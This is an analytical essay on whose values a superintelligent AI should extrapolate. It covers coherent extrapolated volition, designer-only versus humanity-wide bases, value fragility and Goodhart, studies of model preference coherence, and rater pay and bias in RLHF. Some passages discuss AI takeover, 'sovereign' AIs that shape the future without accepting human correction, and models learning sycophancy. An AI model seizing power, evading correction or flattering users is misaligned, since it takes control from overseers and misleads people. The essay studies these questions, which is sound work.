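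A designer can make the same kind of mistake. Roughly 30% of adults worldwide believe that bringing up a child properly requires physical punishment, according to a UNICEF estimate that Kazeev and Phan cite. Suppose one of them designs an AI and wants it to support parents who hit their children. If she wrote this into a specification, training would push the model toward it. Extrapolation would instead start with her reasons for wanting it. If she wants children to become stable adults and thinks hitting them helps, the procedure would give her simulated self the evidence that it harms their development and mental health. She would then drop the policy out of her own concern for children. But if she also thinks that disobedient children deserve pain, the evidence might not change her mind.

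An AI that extrapolated the values of InstructGPT's forty contractors would remove their mistakes about vaccination in the same way that extrapolation would remove the designer's. Defenders of the view therefore need to claim only that the procedure can correct the people whose values it extrapolates, not that designers are wiser than raters.

Proponents also hope that extrapolation can correct errors common to a whole society. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle because they admired them. To avoid this, the Greeks would have needed a test for moral progress that didn't require them to know already where progress led. Arbital's test is whether people would change their minds after learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding themselves better. For example, someone who thinks he wants to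 ban green shoes for the public good might change his mind on realizing how much of his motive was bitterness toward the people who wear them. If extrapolation could rid the Greeks of their admiration for death in battle, it could presumably also correct for the habits a few engineers share from working at the same company.

### Why designers might extrapolate only themselves

Arbital reaches the argument for designer-only extrapolation while discussing animals. It gives two reasons for leaving mammals out of the extrapolation base, even for someone who cares about them. First, if mammals matter morally, people's extrapolated volitions will protect them anyway, whereas including them from the start would lock in that decision even if it were a mistake. Second, caring about animals' welfare doesn't require giving them a vote, since extrapolated animals might want terrible things. Arbital acknowledges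 that the people building the AI could use the same reasons to leave out the rest of humanity.

Applied to designers, the argument implies that they lose nothing, by their own extrapolated standards, if the AI extrapolates only their volition. If giving everyone a say is right by those standards, their extrapolated volition will do so. If it is wrong by those standards, starting with all of humanity would have made the AI do something the designers would reject on full reflection.

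Arbital's reply is mainly about fairness and cooperation. Designers who extrapolate only their own values are "being jerks to everyone else", and they have no particular reason to favor one person's wishes over another's. Other people, unlike other mammals, can also support the project, permit it or try to stop it, so the project could lose their cooperation if the designers leave them out.

This is a good reason for designers to choose a wider base, but it does not show that values extrapolated from the designers alone would be mistaken. The argument's more serious weakness is that it measures success by the designers' extrapolated standards, so acting on an error that remained in those standards would count as success. The argument also assumes that the extrapolation is accurate. If the procedure lost the designers' concern for other people, the base would include no one else's volition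 to restore it.

The contributors' yes-or-no vote in Arbital's design guards against the possibility that most people's extrapolated volitions are selfish and might, for example, allow people to own artificial minds as slaves. If the contributors' extrapolated volition rejected such a result, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's will that would ignore other people if it had unchecked power. The contributors would then vote on the new result, and a second rejection would shut the AI down. Errors could lead the contributors to block a good result or approve a bad one, but they could not write the result themselves.

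### Why Yudkowsky refused programmers a larger vote

Yudkowsky defends equal votes using the example of an imaginary man, Dennis, who thinks it fair that he should own the world. Other people can advise a programmer to ignore Dennis, but they cannot recommend themselves instead, because Yudkowsky would delete an adviser's own name from the advice before considering it. A rule that favors the programmers fails this test, since only they have reason to propose it. He also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting conditions.

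His other reason was that the programmers might be wrong. He complained that people who proposed great moral principles for AI never asked what would happen if they had chosen the wrong ones. He would not write a bill of rights into the first version because he guessed that if he listed ten rights, at least three would be wrong. He proposed extrapolation to avoid relying on the programmers' moral opinions, so it would be odd to use it as a reason for giving them sole control.

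He also limited what programmers could do if they disliked the result. They could turn the AI off but not steer it. They could also try a different kind of extrapolation, but he suggested allowing about three attempts in all. Choosing among three results gives them at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

This limit addresses a way errors could be amplified even if extrapolation worked. A team that kept changing the procedure until it liked the answer would be doing something close to best-of-N, with its present opinions as the reward. The team's choice of result could then bring back mistakes that extrapolation had removed. Arbital gives a related warning that after a dozen attempts, the answer that passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were hidden.

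### Nobel laureates instead of designers

Some people who want to extrapolate from a small group would not choose the designers. In 2011 a writer using the name Phlebas posted *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. The post proposes basing CEV (coherent extrapolated volition) on a distinguished group such as Nobel laureates, perhaps without the Peace Prize winners. Phlebas thought using a single person was too risky because that person might be a psychopath, and expected that choosing the programmers would seem too arbitrary to win support.

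One argument for using laureates is that extrapolation may require detailed brain scans, and scanning billions of people could be impossible or provoke resistance. Laureates are also fairly alike, so their wishes should conflict less and give the AI a clearer answer. Phlebas thought they were more likely than the average person to have humane values, which would offer some protection if the programmers extrapolated badly. The group would only be a starting point, and its extrapolated volition might be to include everyone.

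Several commenters disagreed. One argued that laureates differ from other people mainly in intelligence, which extrapolation should supply anyway, and saw no reason to link great science with good character. Another thought Phlebas underestimated the danger of using people with similar backgrounds, minds and ideologies and "unusually large egos", and suggested a lottery, which would also avoid scanning everyone. The same commenter feared that the AI would harm people outside the group. If the AI were sophisticated enough to reliably pick out the laureates' most altruistic wishes and ignore the rest, using a small group would probably not make it much easier to program.

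Yudkowsky had objected to this kind of selection in 2004. He wrote that programmers who define wisdom and then choose the people who have it are taking over the world by proxy, because the result depends on their definition. Phlebas replied that people can and should judge some groups to be better than others, and that the amount of joy and suffering at stake matters far more than the unfairness of leaving people out.

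The insurance argument is hard to reconcile with the view that extrapolation removes a small group's errors, because laureates would have little advantage over anyone else if it did so reliably. If extrapolation is unreliable, the choice of group matters, but so do the errors its members share. Phlebas conceded that one person or ideology might influence all the laureates. Because laureates are similar, their wishes would be easier to combine, but such an error would also be harder to notice.

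### A first procedure that can rewrite itself

Someone still has to write the procedure that does the correcting. Yudkowsky thought that programmers should try to make it perfect but did not need to succeed. The first version would work out what method of extrapolation people would want and then replace itself with that method. The new version could do the same. The process might end in something quite different, such as a constitution, and if the extrapolation showed that people would want no such system, the AI would shut down in an orderly way.

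For example, the initial dynamic cannot begin with what a wiser person would mean by "wiser", because it cannot yet identify who is wiser. It can first extrapolate what someone would mean by wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, and then what definition that improved person would choose. Each answer has to build on the previous one, so the extrapolation starts from what Yudkowsky calls "the foothills of your current self".

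Self-correction works well if each rewrite removes more error than it introduces. If every rewrite halves an error, three rewrites reduce it to an eighth of its original size. But some procedures have more than one stable endpoint. For example, if every starting point below 5 on a scale moves toward 0 and every starting point above 5 moves toward 10, two procedures that start at 4.9 and 5.1 finish ten points apart. Repeated correction would then enlarge a small difference between two teams of programmers.

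Yudkowsky was willing to accept any of several endpoints "as long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live". This is reasonable if all the endpoints are good, but it doesn't guarantee that they are.

In the comments on the LessWrong post, one critic argued that even a fairly competent AI could work out whether a smaller group was a useful shortcut. Phlebas agreed that an AI might improve a poor initial dynamic but said it was not certain to, because a superintelligence is "not immune to GIGO" (garbage in, garbage out). The programmers decide what it means to increase a person's knowledge. If they define this badly, the first extrapolation will be wrong, and its wrong answer will influence the design of the next version.

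Choosing whose volitions to extrapolate creates a related problem. Yudkowsky wanted the initial dynamic to avoid irreversible steps. He rejected giving each person a separate dynamic partly because a collective dynamic could later be split into individual ones, while separate dynamics would have no way to redesign the whole. A system based on the designers could expand to include everyone, but only if the designers, once extrapolated, wanted it to. If a shared bias kept them from wanting this, outsiders would have no vote to correct them. Starting with all of humanity is not completely safe either, since Yudkowsky admits that a majority might vote to exclude a minority.

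### Errors that extrapolation would keep

The view is most convincing about factual mistakes. An AI can check claims about vaccination or the effects of punishment against evidence, so it can correct them without relying on its designers' opinions. Kazeev and Phan make a similar distinction when they say that accuracy and competence are already part of what "knew more" and "thought faster" mean. Extrapolation may also remove mistakes of reasoning and hidden motives, if the person would reject them once they saw them clearly.

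Extrapolation would not remove values that a group would keep on reflection. The designer who thinks that disobedient children deserve pain may know all the facts about punishment and have no wish to change. Her extrapolated volition would then still favor hurting them, whatever the children thought. One commenter on the LessWrong post observed that extrapolation does not make people nicer unless someone builds niceness into the procedure. This problem is worse for a small group, because a value that is rare in the world may be common within it. For the view to be correct, extrapolation would have to remove idiosyncratic errors of this kind.

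Programmers could add rules to protect other people. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggests that the AI count a preference about another person only if it amounts to concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI counting it. This would stop cruelty toward someone else from influencing the AI. But the post applies the rule to people in the extrapolation base, and if the AI extrapolates only the designers, almost everyone is outside that base. If programmers extended the rule to outsiders, the designers' extrapolated volition would no longer settle everything. The rule is also a moral judgment made in advance, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

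The definition of correction may itself be faulty. Arbital describes phrases such as "know more" as complicated and value-laden, and notes that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred's wish to outgrow his hatred overrides his decision to kill Steve. Most readers will agree with this result, but a procedure that treated strong feelings as more genuine than moral beliefs would reach the opposite one. Kazeev and Phan have a different worry, that extrapolated people might approve of lying to someone for their own good, and they would forbid AI systems to do this even if the extrapolation recommended it.

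Even people who have thought about extrapolation for years can overlook a serious fault. Arbital had cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model" as a way to let a minority's strong preferences outweigh a majority's weak ones. In the original version, delegates bargain over what to do, and their bargaining position depends on what would happen if a randomly chosen delegate became dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives enormous power to anyone who wants to harm the others. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, which is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. Without a deal, the other 99% face an expected value of about 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would be better off accepting a deal that gives them nothing they hoped for. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the criticism and said that anyone who might miss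 this problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

Exposing this fault required someone to examine the procedure and object, but it didn't require any change in the delegates' own values. If the same fault had been in a running system, the AI might have corrected it, but it might also have used the faulty bargaining rule to decide whether to correct it.

Rater training and extrapolation differ in four ways, and the view relies most on the contrast between raters' quick judgments and the long reflection in extrapolation. The view holds only if reflection would remove the errors that distinguish one small group from another, which is partly an empirical question. Whether people are paid matters much less, because an unpaid designer can hold the same false belief as a paid rater. Pretraining might help an AI understand people and supply facts, but the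 argument doesn't require a model trained on human text.

Extrapolation is also meant to partly replace public feedback. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict people's future objections and change course before they had to make them. If the AI extrapolated only the designers' values, however, only their objections would count directly. Other people's objections would matter only as far as the designers' extrapolated selves cared about them.

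## The view that today's models understate the danger

Ali and colleagues found modest effects when they trained models on different groups' ratings. People who hold a third view don't think this shows that a few designers would have little effect on a superintelligence. They think rater effects look small because current training optimizes weakly and because researchers test models on ordinary requests. A superintelligence would optimize much harder, and it would have options that no rater or designer has considered.

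If this view is right, small effects today are weak evidence about the future. People who think slightly wrong values are harmless and people who think such values become disastrous under extreme optimization would both expect modest pool effects in a chatbot, so finding those effects can't settle which group is right.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher and a lead author of Claude's constitution, has examined the assumptions behind this view in several essays. He takes the view seriously but doubts important parts of it.

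### Fragile values and divergent reflection

Value fragility is the claim that slightly different values lead to very different futures under extreme optimization. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines it in terms of "values on reflection", the consistent values a person would endorse after an idealizing process such as extrapolation. Suppose Ann and Bob have slightly different values on reflection. If values are fragile, a future optimized very intensely for Ann's values will probably be worth little according to Bob's.

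A separate claim, which Carlsmith calls "extremely non-convergent reflection", is that two people whose preferences, desires or moral convictions differ slightly will end up with at least somewhat different values after they reflect.

Either claim can be true without the other. If values are fragile but reflection converges, designers and the public would reach the same values, and the designers' idiosyncratic errors would disappear before the AI acted. If reflection does not converge but values are robust, the designers might end up caring more about scientific discovery and less about tradition than other people do, yet still create a future that almost everyone thinks is excellent. The worry about designers is greatest if both claims are true, because the designers would then keep some of their differences from the public, and extreme optimization would make those differences matter enormously.

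Carlsmith thinks this combination is unlikely. His best guess is that non-convergence is false, at least for the most familiar ideas of reflection, because slightly different versions of one person would often end up with the same values. He also would not be surprised if the best future by various other people's reflective values were very good by his own. He calls these guesses, and a team of AI engineers may differ from a farmer in Peru much more than slightly different versions of one person differ from each other.

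As Carlsmith notes in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the usual theoretical argument for fragility also implies that tiny psychological differences between people, or between one person's younger and older selves, would lead to the same disastrous divergence. Readers who find this implausible may suspect that the argument is missing something, while anyone who accepts it should worry about giving any person this much power.

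It also creates a difficulty for anyone who uses fragility to argue against extrapolating only the designers' values. The combined volition of all humanity would differ from Bob's values too, so if any small difference ruins the future for him, a broader base will not save him. A broader base might still help if small differences are tolerable, because it would include his own values. A commenter on another of Carlsmith's essays imagined a world in which people want plenty of tasty food for themselves and do not care whether anyone else starves. An AI that extrapolated the values of only five of these people would feed only those five. None of them would want to be ruled by another, but they could all agree to build an AI that feeds everyone.

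### When a slightly wrong target is safe

The argument for fragility is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become a poor guide once people optimize for it. Among familiar options, those that score well on a slightly wrong measure of value are usually good. But a powerful AI maximizing that measure searches a far larger space of options, where scores may no longer track true value. If the two are completely unrelated there, the top-scoring option would on average be no better than a random arrangement of matter.

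A reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that this cannot happen if the measure is approximately right everywhere. Let U(x) be the true value of an option x and V(x) the value the AI assigns to it, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Let u be the option with the highest true value and v the option the AI chooses because it has the highest V. Then:

1. U(v) ≥ V(v) − ε, because U and V differ by at most ε at v.
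2. V(v) ≥ V(u), because v has the highest V.
3. V(u) ≥ U(u) − ε, because U and V differ by at most ε at u.

Together these give U(v) ≥ U(u) − 2ε, so the AI's choice is worse than the best option by at most 2ε. This bound holds for any number of options and any amount of optimization pressure.

It also shows that an error can become much more frequent without becoming much more harmful. If a flattering answer is only slightly worse than a frank one, each answer does only slight harm, even when strong training has made the model flatter almost every time. Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem predicts when a behavior will become more common, but not how harmful the behavior is.

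### Agreement on ordinary options

The reply is weak because of the word "everywhere". Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of human welfare, and average utilitarians want the highest average. Carlsmith gives these as an example of similar values that may lead to similar actions when an agent pursues them mildly. Suppose U is the average welfare of everyone alive, and V is total welfare divided by eight billion.

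| Option | People | Welfare of each | U (average) | V (total ÷ 8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve diets | 8 billion | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Improve hospitals | 8 billion | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Cure common diseases | 8 billion | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Fill space with people whose lives are barely worth living | 8 trillion | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

U and V are identical as long as the population stays at eight billion, so an AI that could only improve food and medicine would cure common diseases whichever it maximized. If it could also settle space, maximizing V would lead it to create eight trillion people with a welfare of 1, and average welfare would be 79 points lower than it could have been. U and V differ by 999 on this option, so the bound guarantees only that the loss will not exceed 1,998. A total utilitarian would be just as unhappy with an AI that maximized the average, since V would then be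 80 when it could have been 1,000.

A survey about food and hospitals could not reveal which standard a designer held, and tests of rater pools have the same limitation. When two groups' feedback produces similar models, this shows that the groups agree on the kinds of prompts the researchers used, but they could still disagree sharply about situations neither group has considered.

Weak optimization also makes such disagreements hard to discover. Suppose a system generates options at random and one in a million is remote. A best-of-N system that samples 100 options has a 0.01% chance of finding a remote one, while a system that samples ten million has a 99.995% chance. Developers who tested only the weaker system would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

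However, a flawed measure does not always fail under a wide search. Suppose U and V follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. The option with the highest V will have a true value that is on average 2.9 standard deviations above the mean if it is chosen from a thousand options, and 4.4 if it is chosen from a million. More searching leads to better choices here, even though V is imperfect, because the relationship between V and U is the same at the extremes as elsewhere. Defenders of fragility therefore need to show that this relationship changes as options become stranger.

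The disagreement is then about how values generalize from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. Yudkowsky now describes the problem similarly. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current technology is too poor to produce a near miss, such as an AI that cares about love and happiness but not music. He expects an AI to learn values that are roughly right in its training situations but are best satisfied by something very different from what its developers hoped for.

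Extrapolation is itself a method for generalizing values. An AI extrapolating a group of total utilitarians could show their simulated selves the eight trillion barely tolerable lives and ask whether they still wanted to maximize the total. Some would probably give up the theory, and others would accept the result. If the designers accepted it and the public would not, reflection would not have removed the difference between them, and the AI would act on it.

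The AI might also misjudge what the designers would say, even if its model of them was accurate on every question they had ever answered. The reader who gave the bound added that in very unfamiliar situations, two agents may disagree about what it means to satisfy the first agent's values, and there may be no privileged answer. The AI could then have an error that none of its designers shared, and adding designers would not necessarily reduce it.

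### Would a superintelligence optimize that hard?

Carlsmith treats extreme optimization as a further assumption that needs its own defense. Discussions of superintelligence often imagine an agent that cares only about outcomes, always wants more resources, and values even the most distant future as much as the present. An intelligent agent could instead have several goals, refuse certain actions whatever their results, or stop caring about resources once it had enough. Some researchers are also looking for ways to build capable systems that pursue a goal only mildly or that avoid large effects on the world.

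The objection is especially relevant to designers' values because they are much closer to the public's than an alien goal would be. Even mild optimization for paperclips alone would produce little that people value, but an AI that wanted what five engineers want on reflection would probably benefit other people with most of what it did, until it reached options so extreme that the engineers' values and other people's would favor different choices.

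Designer-only extrapolation, however, seems to require the kind of AI Carlsmith is most pessimistic about. Yudkowsky calls an AI a "sovereign" if it wants exactly what people would want on extrapolation, so that it can safely shape the whole future without accepting human correction. Carlsmith grants that if an AI's long-term goals are not exactly right, and give no significant weight to anything that is, then optimizing them extremely hard would produce a world of almost no value to people. He concludes that developers should not try to build a sovereign. He prefers an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, because this kind of safety tolerates more error. For example, an AI with a slightly odd idea of honesty will sometimes say odd things, but that idea gives it no particular reason to take over the world.

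Someone who accepts this advice would build neither designer-only extrapolation nor a version for all humanity. If somebody builds the designer-only version anyway, the designers' errors are just as dangerous.

Carlsmith also objects that pessimists count a chatbot's bizarre behavior in a new situation as evidence that alignment is difficult, but don't count good behavior in new situations as evidence that it is easy. He thinks both should count. By the same reasoning, a person who cites the growth of sycophancy as a warning cannot dismiss small rater effects. Good behavior on somewhat unfamiliar prompts is some evidence that values generalize well, but it is much weaker evidence about a sovereign, which would have to act well forever and through every change it made to itself. Carlsmith finds that prospect intimidating.

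### Limited wants and concern for others

Even under extreme optimization, the designers' future might be good for other people if the designers cared about them. Carlsmith uses "niceness" to mean placing some value, for its own sake, on things going well by the values another person would hold on reflection. An AI optimizing for the values of nice designers would also pursue other people's values.

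How much this helps depends on whether people's wants have limits. Suppose the AI gives a weight of 0.99 to what the designers want for themselves and 0.01 to what everyone else wants, and let s be the share of resources that everyone else receives. If value is proportional to resources, the AI maximizes

0.99(1 − s) + 0.01s

Every unit it gives to other people costs more than it adds, so they receive nothing. If each additional unit matters less than the one before, a logarithm is a better description, and the AI maximizes

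0.99 ln(1 − s) + 0.01 ln s

This is highest when 0.01/s = 0.99/(1 − s), which gives s = 0.01. Other people now receive 1% of everything. If "everything" means the resources of many galaxies, 1% could give everyone alive today a wonderful life.

So a small amount of concern may be enough if both groups' wants become easier to satisfy as they get more resources. Carlsmith points out several ways this could fail. A person may sincerely wish every ant well and still never act on it, because other priorities always come first. Other people may have wants that 1% of the resources would do little to satisfy. The designers must also know how to help without imposing their own idea of a good life, so they still have to find out what other people would want.

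Some values are also robust because most possible futures satisfy them. Someone who mainly wants the future to be free of suffering will be fairly content with most possible futures, including empty ones, because most arrangements of matter do not suffer. They have less to fear from somebody else's extrapolated volition, unless it requires a great deal of suffering.

### Dividing the power

Many people think value fragility matters less when power is divided among several agents. Carlsmith reports this intuition but has not found a convincing argument for it. If none of the agents shares your values, each might fill its own part of the universe with something you consider worthless.

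Two replies to Carlsmith's essay try to supply an argument. Owen Cotton-Barratt observes that if a single mind implements a slightly wrong idea of the correct values, nothing outside that mind can correct it. Agents who have to live with each other tend to reward considerate behavior, and a group with several viewpoints is less likely to overlook something important than a group with only one. Matthew Barnett gives the example of an entirely selfish person. Everyone else has different values and could easily take all his property, but laws and moral norms usually leave him some freedom and a small share of the world's wealth, so he does fairly well by his own selfish standards.

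These arguments do little to ease concern about designer-only extrapolation, which would give one AI the values of one group and leave no outside force to correct it. They better support having several systems with different extrapolation bases. Basing a single AI on all of humanity would bring in more viewpoints, but if the extrapolation procedure were faulty, there would still be no other system to resist the result.

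### Do stronger models have more coherent preferences?

Rater effects might also be small today because current models' preferences may be too contradictory for any leaning picked up from raters to guide them consistently. An AI can optimize a goal very hard only if the goal is reasonably consistent, and Carlsmith notes that if a value system contradicts itself, it may be unclear what optimizing it would mean. If preferences become more coherent as models become more capable, the same leaning could have larger effects later.

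Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found evidence of such a trend. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which each model preferred. They then tried to fit a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. Because models do not always give the same answer, each outcome x had an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), with

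P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

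Mazeika and colleagues mostly relied on what models say they prefer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead inferred preferences from the choices models made, and again found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome ordered from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose the ladder's outcome as that outcome improved. Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%.

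Pass rates did not rise steadily with size. The table gives the results for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning before each answer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three versions, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. But with reasoning, the pass rate of GLM-4.5, an open model, fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. The test is strict, because a single small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. In 77% of comparisons, the models' choices still showed a statistically significant trend across the ladder. The two teams' findings are therefore partly compatible, because a model may have a recognizable overall ranking and still contradict it often.

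A model's preferences may also depend on its task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no setting. The broad order of preferences stayed much the same, but the rates at which the models would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. On comparisons between countries, the smallest model changed least with the setting and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most.

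Coherent preferences also don't necessarily motivate a model. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of new choices by seven models. They then told the models that if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one only 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. The models could have done better, since urging them to try hard produced the preferred version 76.8% of the time. A preference that appears when a model chooses between two options may therefore have no effect on its other work.

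Errors can also be inconsistent. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But they also found that combining several attempts reduces the inconsistency. This would remove much of the variance but not the bias, so a leaning that came from the designers would remain.

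*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes the relationship between coherence and capability as disputed. But models may become more coherent even if scale alone doesn't make them so. According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), developers increasingly train models directly to give consistent answers.

Even clear results from these experiments would be weak evidence about extrapolation, because they measure a model's own preferences or errors, whereas an extrapolating AI would have to work out what particular people would want after reflection. An AI with coherent preferences could still misjudge those people, or it could understand them correctly and adopt their mistakes. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied a task closer to extrapolation, in which a model reads a description of a person's preferences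 and estimates, for example, how much that person would pay for something. They tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. The models were inconsistent even on these everyday purchases, without having to predict how the person's wishes would change on reflection.

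## Whether pay makes raters a poor comparison for designers

Raters are paid to do a task that someone else has set, whereas designers choose their own task and usually care how it turns out. If the errors in rater training come from the conditions of paid work, we might not expect designers to make the same errors.

The strength of this argument depends on whether those conditions produce noise or shared bias. Designers don't fill in timed forms, but they also work under shared pressures.

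### How developers buy ratings

AI companies often find raters through intermediaries. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Anthropic, for example, uses several data-work platforms to recruit and manage the people who compare its models' outputs. Pay depends heavily on who the raters are and where they live. Scale AI's platform Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). Civil rights lawyers could earn $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

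Ordinary raters earn far less, even in rich countries. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. A union that campaigns for these workers helped run the survey, so dissatisfied people may have been more likely to answer.

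Some projects pay by the task and test raters before letting them start. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025), a study of memory in language models, paid $5 for 40 judgments and accepted only people who got nine out of ten test questions right. In *CrossNews-UA* (2025), raters judged how similar two news stories were and earned $0.26 for an accepted answer. If the majority disagreed with them, they earned $0.15, provided they had added valid comments.

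Experts now do much of the work that requires professional judgment. Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers, hired over 30,000 of them in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Many write standards for judging answers instead of choosing the better of two. A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows Katya, a writer who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project to write questions that users might ask, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Managers called the developer only "the client", so Katya did not know whose AI she was training.

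Highly paid raters do not necessarily have better working conditions. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The scoring rules kept changing, and her colleagues feared that one bad rating would end their contracts. But Bianet found that other contractors thrive on this flexible, well-paid work.

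### Noise and shared bias in paid work

Careless work mostly produces noise. Suppose attentive raters prefer one answer by 60 to 40, but 30% of raters click at random to finish sooner. The recorded preference is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50%, or 57%. Random clicking makes the group's preference look weaker, but it can't create a preference in a group that has none.

Time limits can cause both kinds of error. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints a Guardian report that raters of Google's AI had their time for a task cut from 30 minutes to 15. In the union's survey, more than half of the workers with a time allowance thought it was often too short for accurate work. Rushed raters make scattered mistakes, but they may also take the same shortcut, such as trusting the more confident answer. It is unclear how much such errors affect Google's models.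 Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reported Google's reply that ratings help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

Paying people for agreement gives them a reason to make the same mistake. In *CrossNews-UA*, a rater who thought two stories were different but expected most others to call them similar would earn 73% more by answering "similar". If everyone reasoned this way, the raters could agree on an answer that few of them believed. The project let raters appeal, which weakens this incentive. But a developer who took high agreement as proof of quality could not tell honest agreement from raters correctly guessing each other's answers.

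Quality checks against the designers' own answers work similarly, except that raters have to guess what the designers think. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), a study of people who collect and label data, found that instructions and accuracy scores impose clients' views on the data. Raters who want to keep their jobs learn to give the client's answer, which spreads the designers' own bias through the pool.

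Raters who secretly ask a chatbot can introduce a bias that neither they nor the designers started with. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed answers written by AI. They cite another study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research subjects, admitted using AI for open-ended questions. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing one, so raters in ordinary RLHF may be less tempted to use AI. But Mercor told reporters that it had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI.

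*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labeled quotations from community discussions by theme. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. People who saw suggestions adopted them so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. They worked no faster, but they felt more confident. They also failed simple checks of understanding about as often as the others did, so those checks would not have revealed the influence. If forty raters consult the same model, they can all repeat its mistakes.

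### Judgments made under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions might also change what raters like. Their paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but does not measure the effect. They suggest that people who work under lasting strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval and postpone practical advice. Because raters often share an employer, a schedule and a stream of distressing material, their preferences could shift together.

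A calculation with their illustrative numbers shows how this could affect a model. Suppose unstrained raters split evenly between a comforting answer and a practical one, and strained raters are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting one. If 20% of judgments come from strained raters, the comforting answer wins 53% of comparisons (50% + 0.2 × 15%). The reward model then scores it about 0.12 higher, which is ln(0.53/0.47). If the base model produced the two answers equally often, the trained model would give the comforting one 53% of the time at β = 1 and 77% at β = 10.

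Most of the evidence that this work causes strain comes from content moderation, where people review violent or abusive posts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the strain might reach preference data if moderators move on to comparing model outputs, or if the comparisons themselves involve abuse or self-harm. Their audit would put 200 prompts to several models. If strain makes models more comforting, the effect should appear mainly when users are lonely or distressed, whereas a general training preference for warmth should affect responses to all the prompts.

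Even a positive result would not prove the hypothesis, since a company may have chosen to make its model comforting in a crisis. A better test would compare raters under neutral and stressful conditions, or follow individual raters to see whether their choices change as they read more distressing material. Companies have the records needed for the second test.

### What correlation does to a large group

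The statistics of shared conditions are better established. Suppose each person's error has variance σ² and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of n errors is

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

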